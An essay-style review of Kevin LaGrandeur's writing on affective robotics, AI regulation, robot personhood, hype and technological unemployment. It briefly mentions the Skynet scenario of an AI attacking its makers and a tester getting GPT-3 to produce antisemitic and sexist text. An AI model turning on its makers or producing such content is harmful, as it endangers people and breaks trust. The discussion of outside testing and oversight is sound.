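Giving machines feelings might be one way to prevent a revolt. LaGrandeur's book chapter on machine emotion surveys *affective robotics*, work on robots that imitate or have emotions, or that arouse them in people. Supporters of the field hope that emotions will eventually lead robots to develop moral codes, which would keep them safe as they become more powerful. They also hope that people and robots will become attached to each other, so that robots can serve as companions and helpers.

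In a talk, *The Ethical and Social Ramifications of Rossler’s Blueprint for Making Benevolent Robots* (2013), LaGrandeur examined a plan by the German complexity theorist Otto Rössler. As LaGrandeur explains it, the plan works like this:

1. Rössler models a brain with two differential equations, which describe how something changes over time. One chooses a direction of movement, and the other builds an internal picture of the outside world.
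2. Together they work out where the individual should go, when and in what order, so as to survive in the short run. Rössler calls this "spatial Darwinism." Attraction to good things and avoidance of bad ones play the part of emotions.
3. Many animals survive by bonding with a mother figure, as the zoologist Konrad Lorenz famously described. If equations can capture what brains do, a programmer should be able to give a machine the same tendency. Its best path would then be to stay near one particular human.
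4. A human infant bonds with its mother through her smile. She shares a piece of apple, the infant offers a piece back to get another smile, and her delight gives it a new experience, pleasure in somebody else's joy. The philosopher Leibniz based his idea of benevolence on this pleasure.
5. The machine would learn in the same way that giving things to its human brings a good response, so it would keep giving. The human would become attached to it in return.

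LaGrandeur objects that Rössler's model does not distinguish bonding from merely staying close. Even a machine that did bond might be attached only to its operator, which he thinks could cause more trouble than it prevents. He also doubts that a machine's idea of benevolence would match ours and warns that its goals might evolve into something alien. In the slides for the talk, he calls benevolent machines "a noble goal" but concludes that Rössler's methods would produce at best an imitation of benevolence.

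The objection about attachment is the strongest. Leibniz wanted benevolence to extend to more and more people, whereas Rössler's machine starts by preferring one person. A care robot that bonds with an elderly man might keep bringing him sweets his doctor has forbidden because they make him smile, and it might be no use to the woman in the next room. A robot bonded to a criminal could be both loyal and dangerous.

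LaGrandeur also asks whether it would be ethical to create suffering in a superintelligent machine, which leaves Rössler with a dilemma. If separation from its human really distresses the machine, its builders have made it able to suffer so that it will obey. If it feels nothing, its attachment is only a pattern of behavior, which might not hold in a situation its designers never imagined. Still, merely imitating emotion is less of a problem than LaGrandeur suggests. He usually follows Aristotle in caring more about what a servant does than what it is, and by that standard a machine that reliably acted kindly would be good enough.

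It's also not clear that benevolence would prevent the accidents that worry LaGrandeur. His real-life parallel to Skynet, the defense computer that decides to attack its makers in the *Terminator* films, is a South African anti-aircraft gun that killed nine friendly soldiers in 2007. But the gun malfunctioned, and benevolence would not have prevented that.

People have become attached to machines, as was hoped, but without Rössler's equations. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these users would rather deal with the chatbot than with people, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

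The survey is about users' feelings and provides no evidence that emotion makes machines moral. If anything, it is a reason to consider the two hopes of affective robotics separately, because people can grow fond of a machine whether or not it is safe.

### Regulation from the ground up

In the 2020 article, LaGrandeur argues that regulation should start with individuals and reach governments last. He begins with consumers because companies build machines to do work that people want to offload. Drivers already let their phones choose the route, and some Tesla owners have died while relying on the cars' autopilot.

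LaGrandeur wants developers to consider the ethics of a project before starting it, abandon anything too risky, and keep watching for problems after release. His model is the Harvard geneticist George Church, who made an ethics expert a permanent member of his research team. For a list of questions to ask, LaGrandeur recommends a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that condensed 36 documents on AI ethics into eight themes. These are safety and security, fairness, privacy, human control, explainability, accountability, professional conduct by developers, and the promotion of human values.

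He calls these themes a consensus among developers. The consensus is rather thin, because people can agree on all eight and still disagree about what to do when two conflict. For example, a company that publishes its training data to be transparent may expose somebody's private messages.

Professional bodies and companies form the third level. LaGrandeur praises OpenAI for letting outsiders test GPT-3, its 2020 text generator, before general release. One of them, Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, got it to produce antisemitic and sexist tweets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that such concerns were a big part of why the company was starting with a test version and reviewing apps for safety. LaGrandeur takes this as evidence that the company's concern was sincere. Perhaps it was, but a polite reply to a critic is weak evidence because it takes little effort. The episode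 is better evidence that outside scrutiny is useful, since Pesenti, who publicized the problem, worked for another company.

LaGrandeur calls government regulation a "last resort" because fewer people with AI expertise take part in it, and the results can be silly or harmful. He still thinks some outside body is necessary because even careful developers cannot foresee every problem before release. Some applications, such as facial recognition and deepfake videos, are also too easy for bad actors to use, and bad actors will not restrain themselves. So he asks why AI should not have something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies the safety of aircraft in the United States.

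The comparison with the FAA supports more regulation than he proposes. The agency certifies a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, rather than waiting to see whether the manufacturer's self-restraint fails. A regulator modeled on it would be involved early, even if engineers did most of the checking.

In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would be close to the aviation model. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The oversight body would still need to hire people with the expertise that LaGrandeur thinks governments lack.

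The two senators evidently trusted self-restraint less than LaGrandeur did. Their distrust doesn't prove that self-restraint has failed, but it is the weakest part of his argument. Self-restraint works only if every developer capable of building a dangerous system practices it, and he gives no reason to expect that.

### Robot personhood and the independent machine

LaGrandeur's main example of silly regulation is a 2017 European Union report. It recommended giving AI systems certain rights of legal personhood so that courts could hold them liable for damage. He says anyone who knows about AI would find the idea ridiculous, and notes that 156 experts signed a letter deriding it. He asks how an AI could compensate anybody. He says no human-level AI can act independently, and none is likely to "in the near future, either—or even in the far future."

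This prediction has held up poorly. Companies now sell AI agents that take a general instruction and then write, run and correct software for hours with little supervision. The agents depend on users to set their goals, but they do skilled work without line-by-line direction, which makes them excellent artificial slaves in LaGrandeur's own terms.

That is enough independence to make liability a practical question. If an agent damages a stranger's business while carrying out a vague instruction, a court has to decide whether the user or the developer should pay. Legal personhood is still a poor answer, because an AI has no money unless somebody gives it some, and a company could use an AI "person" to avoid paying for damage done by its own product. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would instead let courts hold AI companies liable for harm their models cause. LaGrandeur was probably right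 to reject the European proposal, but wrong to call it a solution in search of a problem.

His scorn also seems to conflict with his 2014 paper on personhood, in which he warned against narrow definitions because apologists for slavery had used them to exclude real people. The two positions are compatible if he used *personhood* in different senses, rejecting a liability rule in 2020 and defending the moral standing of possible minds in 2014. A legislature can make a company a legal person without believing it has feelings, and it can refuse that status to a chatbot without deciding whether chatbots could ever matter morally.

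But he doesn't draw this distinction in the 2020 article. He dismisses the proposal partly because machines lack human-level intelligence and independence, the kind of test he had warned about six years earlier. It is also hard to see why anyone should prepare generous definitions for artificial persons who will probably never exist. The positions can be reconciled only by dropping part of his argument against the European report.

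### The dangers of hype

In *The Consequences of AI Hype* (2023), LaGrandeur argued that hype pushes companies to develop and adopt AI too quickly because they fear being left behind. He argued that it also strips the nuance from public debate about how to use the technology and makes workers needlessly anxious about their jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes the related criticism that journalists often treat ethical questions about AI as mere predictions about future technology, as though everyone already knew what would be right.

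LaGrandeur has himself both overestimated and underestimated AI. In 2013 he called the *Terminator* scenario extreme but "not unreasonable," and seven years later he thought independent human-level AI unlikely even in the far future. His point about haste does not depend on either forecast, because a company that installs a program before testing it takes a risk whether or not the program is as good as its sellers claim.

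The point about haste also weakens his earlier trust in self-restraint. If companies rush because they fear their competitors, one that pauses may lose business to one that doesn't, and only a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage. LaGrandeur seems to have moved toward this view. According to the notes for an interview with him, Socially Conscious AI's *AI Hype and Its Real-world Impact*, he discussed the "vital role" of government regulation. In another, El Podcast's *Why AI Hype is More Dangerous Than You Think*, he talked about unregulated weapons and surveillance, and about brain-computer interfaces that might widen the gap between rich and poor. According to the host's notes, he warned that people could lose their say over "what it means to be human" unless rules and ethical limits restrain the technology.

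## Technological unemployment and the book Surviving the Machine Age

*Surviving the Machine Age*, the 2017 collection that LaGrandeur edited with the sociologist James Hughes, is about technological unemployment, the loss of work to machines. Its ten chapters cover how serious the problem might become and what societies could do about it. LaGrandeur wrote only the opening chapter, with Hughes, and some of the other contributors go much further than he does.

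In an early draft of that chapter, *Robots and Unemployment in the Early Twenty-First Century*, the two editors describe conflicting estimates of how many jobs machines could take over. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that machines could take over almost half of American jobs within a few decades. A 2016 paper for the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) put the figure at about 9 percent. The estimates differ because Frey and Osborne assumed that machines would take over whole jobs, while the OECD paper looked at the separate tasks within each job. For example, a bank clerk whose software does all the sums may still spend the day talking to customers.

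LaGrandeur and Hughes side with the pessimists about the near future, but they hope that new kinds of work will appear in the long run. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that machines would replace a third of US jobs by 2025, which did not happen. As an example of software replacing journalists, they mention a program at the Associated Press that wrote 1,000 stories a month, 14 times what the staff had produced before. The staff had therefore been writing only about 70 such stories a month, so most of the program's output was stories that nobody had been writing.

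LaGrandeur returned to the subject of employment in 2020, this time writing alone. He argued that industry's reliance on AI was endangering jobs and social stability, and that it was a bigger risk than individuals letting their phones make decisions. Companies were also using AI to evaluate job applications and interview candidates, which he said had led to discriminatory hiring. Such software is a good example of his paradox of self-displacement, because it saves a manager from reading hundreds of applications, but she may no longer know why it rejected somebody.

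He also discussed ways to mitigate technological unemployment in a video for the book's publisher, according to IEET's *Kevin LaGrandeur on Surviving the Machine Age* (2017). By 2023, he was complaining that hype about AI made workers needlessly anxious. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the draft's reference to "massive unemployment," although a person can believe both that a danger is real and that salesmen exaggerate it.

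### Why this wave of automation might be different

Economists use the term *creative destruction* for the process by which an innovation destroys some jobs and creates more. James Clark, director of the World Technology Network, accepts in his chapter that this worked well in past industrial revolutions, but he gives four reasons why it may fail now.

If machines take over an occupation in five years instead of fifty, workers cannot stay in it until they retire while their children learn something else. That speed is a good reason to expect a painful transition, but there could still be plenty of jobs afterward.

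The breadth of the change is a stronger reason. Hughes noted in an earlier article that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service work grew from a quarter of the US labor force to three quarters in the twentieth century. People who left farms and factories could move into offices and shops. LaGrandeur and Hughes point out that software is now replacing call-center staff and financial traders as well as manual workers. If machines can do office work too, it is much less clear where displaced workers should go.

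Clark also points to globalization, because new technology now reaches many countries at about the same time. This seems the weakest of the four, since globalization could spread job losses but also gives new industries more customers. It makes the damage from machines harder to measure too, because moving factories abroad eliminated some of the same working-class jobs.

Finally, people live longer, so those who lose their jobs have more years to pay for. Danaher (2017) adds in *Building a Postwork Utopia* that longer healthy lives will not bring the economic benefits their supporters promise if people have no work to do in the extra years. He suggests that games could become an important part of a good life without work.

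Even together, these four reasons do not show that work will run out, because machines would also have to take most of the new jobs as they appear. In his chapter, the economist Robin Hanson imagines this happening, with computer copies of particular human brains doing nearly all the work and people living on their investments or becoming copies themselves. Most economists, however, think innovation creates enough jobs to replace those it destroys, partly because somebody has to build and service the machines.

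Earlier predictions are another reason for caution. A commission that President Lyndon Johnson created in 1964 recommended a guaranteed minimum income to help workers through an expected wave of automation. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) note that the wave never came, and that a substantially larger share of Americans had jobs in 2024 than in 1964. The comparison is imperfect because many women entered paid work in between, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines have been using up the available jobs for sixty years.

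Clark makes a better point, which holds even if this time is no different. According to a review by Claudio Gutierrez in *Science & Technology Studies*, he reminds readers that the people who lose jobs are not the ones who get the new jobs. A town that loses a thousand warehouse jobs does not benefit when a distant city hires a thousand software engineers. Creative destruction can therefore succeed by the economists' measure and still ruin many lives, which is reason enough for governments to help.

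### What the job figures for 2026 show

Findings about technological unemployment depend on what researchers count. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, examined 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals and found that economists had defined the term in different ways. Recent studies also measure different things, including total employment, hiring, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations.

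Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-old Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower relative to their peers. Their paper's title nevertheless begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

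A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in November 2026 under the title *1m+ missing jobs*, finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people who were never hired rather than to layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

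Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Young people were also having more trouble getting hired in occupations with little exposure to AI. Something that hurts young applicants everywhere, such as a weak economy, could therefore account for part of what looks like an effect of AI in the other studies. A general cause like this cannot easily explain why exposed occupations in France did worse than others. The Burning Glass figure is more vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that the old trend would have continued.

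The figures give some support to the book's claims about the breadth of technology's effects on work, but little to its claims about mass unemployment. LaGrandeur and Hughes expected low-wage workers to suffer first and thought that creative work and managing people were safer. In his own chapter, Hughes expects the number of jobs for designers, information specialists and public relations professionals to grow for a time. So far, the clearest signs of trouble are among office workers at the start of their careers.

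The emphasis on hiring also shifts attention from workers who lose their jobs to machines, the typical victims in this debate, to graduates whom nobody hires. These graduates have no severance pay, may not qualify for unemployment insurance, and have no old skills to update. They may also have to get past the automated interviewers that worried LaGrandeur in 2020.

### Shorter hours and basic income

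As near-term remedies, LaGrandeur and Hughes propose shortening the working day to six hours, guaranteeing everyone a basic income, and charging internet companies small fees for the personal data and unpaid programming they use. The fees would fund small incomes for the public and help make technology cheaper for poor people.

The editors' main evidence for shorter hours is a Swedish hospital that moved 89 nurses and doctors to six-hour days and hired 15 more people. The unit then performed 20 percent more operations, and hardly anyone called in sick. The editors say such experiments cost surprisingly little, although the hospital's director called this one expensive, at about $123,000 a month. There is also a tension in the argument, because the extra productivity that makes shorter hours affordable reduces the number of jobs they create. If the staff had been working eight hours a day,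 replacing all the lost time would have taken about 30 new employees, twice as many as the hospital hired.

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. The editors trace the idea to Thomas Paine, although his 1797 proposal was to give every young adult a single grant of fifteen pounds, not a regular payment. Their version would replace unemployment insurance, welfare payments and food stamps. They expect it to encourage people to find work, because recipients would keep whatever they earned on top of it.

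Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, argues in his chapter that the policy is morally justified. He says that everyone helps to create an economy's wealth, that the rich benefit greatly from this effort, and that automation will make production almost limitless. He concludes that everyone deserves enough to live on. In a 2017 speech, *It's Time for Technology to Serve all Humankind with Unconditional Basic Income*, he called separating income from work the most important action for humanity's future.

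Santens describes basic income as "the abolition of enslavement once and for all." Employees are not slaves, since they can quit, but someone who will go hungry without a job can't easily refuse one. A basic income large enough to live on would make it easier to refuse. A payment that large is expensive. The draft cites an estimate by *The Economist* that a Swiss proposal would have cost 30 percent of the country's annual output, which would take a great many tiny fees to raise.

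Critics also doubt the effects of basic income. Meyer (2017), in *No need for basic income*, argues that it would increase inequality. That is a serious risk if a flat payment replaces programs that give more to those who need more. Marchant, Stevens and Hennessy (2014), in *Technology, Unemployment & Policy Options*, feared that paying people without requiring them to work would weaken the work ethic, create an alienated underclass and leave people without a purpose.

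*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports a large American trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked roughly one to two hours less per week than the comparison group. This result counts against the editors' hope that people would work more, but it is far from a collapse of the work ethic. The trial cannot show what people would do if the payments were permanent or if jobs were scarce.

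### Badges, education and abundance

Yvonne Stevens and Gary Marchant, who both study the law of new technologies, propose a different reward. People would earn digital badges for activities that society considers meaningful, such as caring for children, volunteering or writing free software. They could exchange the badges for goods and services that are "desired but not necessary for basic living."

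The idea developed from a harsher 2014 proposal, in which Marchant and colleagues suggested an online index that would use personal data to score everyone's social contributions. They wanted the system to help people get food, shelter and health care, but pay and entitlements would depend on the score. Restricting badges to extras is a clear improvement, because a low score would no longer leave anyone without food.

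An invented example shows how the two proposals differ. Maria, a 52-year-old translator who earns $3,500 a month, loses her job to a computer program. Her rent is $1,100, and she spends two days a week looking after her mother. Under the existing rules in this example, she would get $1,600 a month in unemployment insurance for six months and nothing after that.

If a basic income of $1,000 a month replaces the insurance, Maria has less money for the first six months and comes out ahead in total only in the tenth month. After that she is much better off, because the payments continue and she can retrain or take a part-time job without losing them. But she still cannot pay the rent from the basic income alone, and nobody recognizes the care she gives her mother.

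Badges do give Maria recognition for that care. She might exchange them for concert tickets or a weekend by the sea, and feel that her neighbors value what she does. But she cannot use them for rent or groceries, so she could not live on badges alone. Stevens and Marchant intend them to supplement other income, which Maria needs first.

Badges also require somebody to decide which activities count. Stevens and Marchant cite China's plans for a national "social credit" database as a precedent, which is more alarming than reassuring. An official who can reward people for volunteering could refuse to reward those who volunteer for the opposition. In *Policy solutions to technological unemployment*, Stevens and Marchant (2017) recommend combining several policies and do not present any single one as a "magic bullet".

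The philosopher David Gunkel would reform education instead. In his chapter *Rage Against the Machine*, Gunkel (2017) proposes that universities change their structure from the top while teachers and students make smaller changes that could help them immediately. His proposal is more relevant now that young people seem to have the most trouble finding work. Better training helps when employers cannot find the skills they need, but if there are too few jobs, it mostly changes who gets them.

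Melanie Swan looks furthest ahead with her "abundance economics." She expects automation to end the scarcity of the material goods people need to survive, and then to let the economy concentrate on the social goods that help them thrive. This goal is attractive but more plausible for some goods than others. A company can copy a song a million times for almost nothing, but not an apartment in the center of Paris. Abundance also wouldn't help Maria unless she had some claim on what the machines produced.

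### Who owns the machines?

Gutierrez strongly recommends the book and admires its imagination, but he finds it biased toward the United States and Europe, with too little about China and almost nothing about poor people in the global south. In his view, workers often appear as "others," as if the authors did not work for a living themselves. He also objects that most contributors treat the private ownership of machines as almost a fact of nature, and he wants a deeper discussion of what work is.

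The editors' draft shows what he means about workers. They write that society must compensate for "our replacement by machines," but in the next sentence the people who need help are "the workers at the bottom." They partly address geography by proposing to use some of the fees from internet companies to develop cheap technology for poor regions, but they write little about how people there see the problem.

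Santens comes closest to answering the complaint about ownership, because he thinks everyone has a claim on wealth that everyone helped to create. His answer would not satisfy the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020), who objects in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* that the usual argument for a basic income in a world without work leaves the automated factories in private hands and merely abolishes the means test for welfare. The draft's example of Alaska, which pays residents a yearly share of its oil money, suggests that a state could go further by owning part of the machines and paying everybody a dividend.

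The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that debates about AI distract from the more basic problem of employers' power over workers. LaGrandeur and Hughes partly agree. They say that only unions ended the violence of earlier industrial revolutions, and that the decline of American unions has left workers about as powerless as they were 120 years ago. Yet, oddly, none of their four remedies would strengthen unions.

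Danaher asks what could make a life without work worthwhile. Thomas Philbeck, a philosopher who works with the World Economic Forum, questions whether economic growth should remain society's goal. He also discusses implants that might help people compete with machines. The editors hope these implants will eventually create new occupations, but Philbeck warns that they could widen the gap between people who have such skills and those who do not.

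LaGrandeur could have contributed more to this discussion. Küsters and Schneider begin their history with Aristotle, but the editors' draft goes back only two hundred years and does not mention artificial slaves. Aristotle's remark that self-moving tools would leave masters with no need of slaves is directly relevant to Gutierrez's question about ownership, because the master would own the tools and the people he no longer needed would have to find another way to support themselves.
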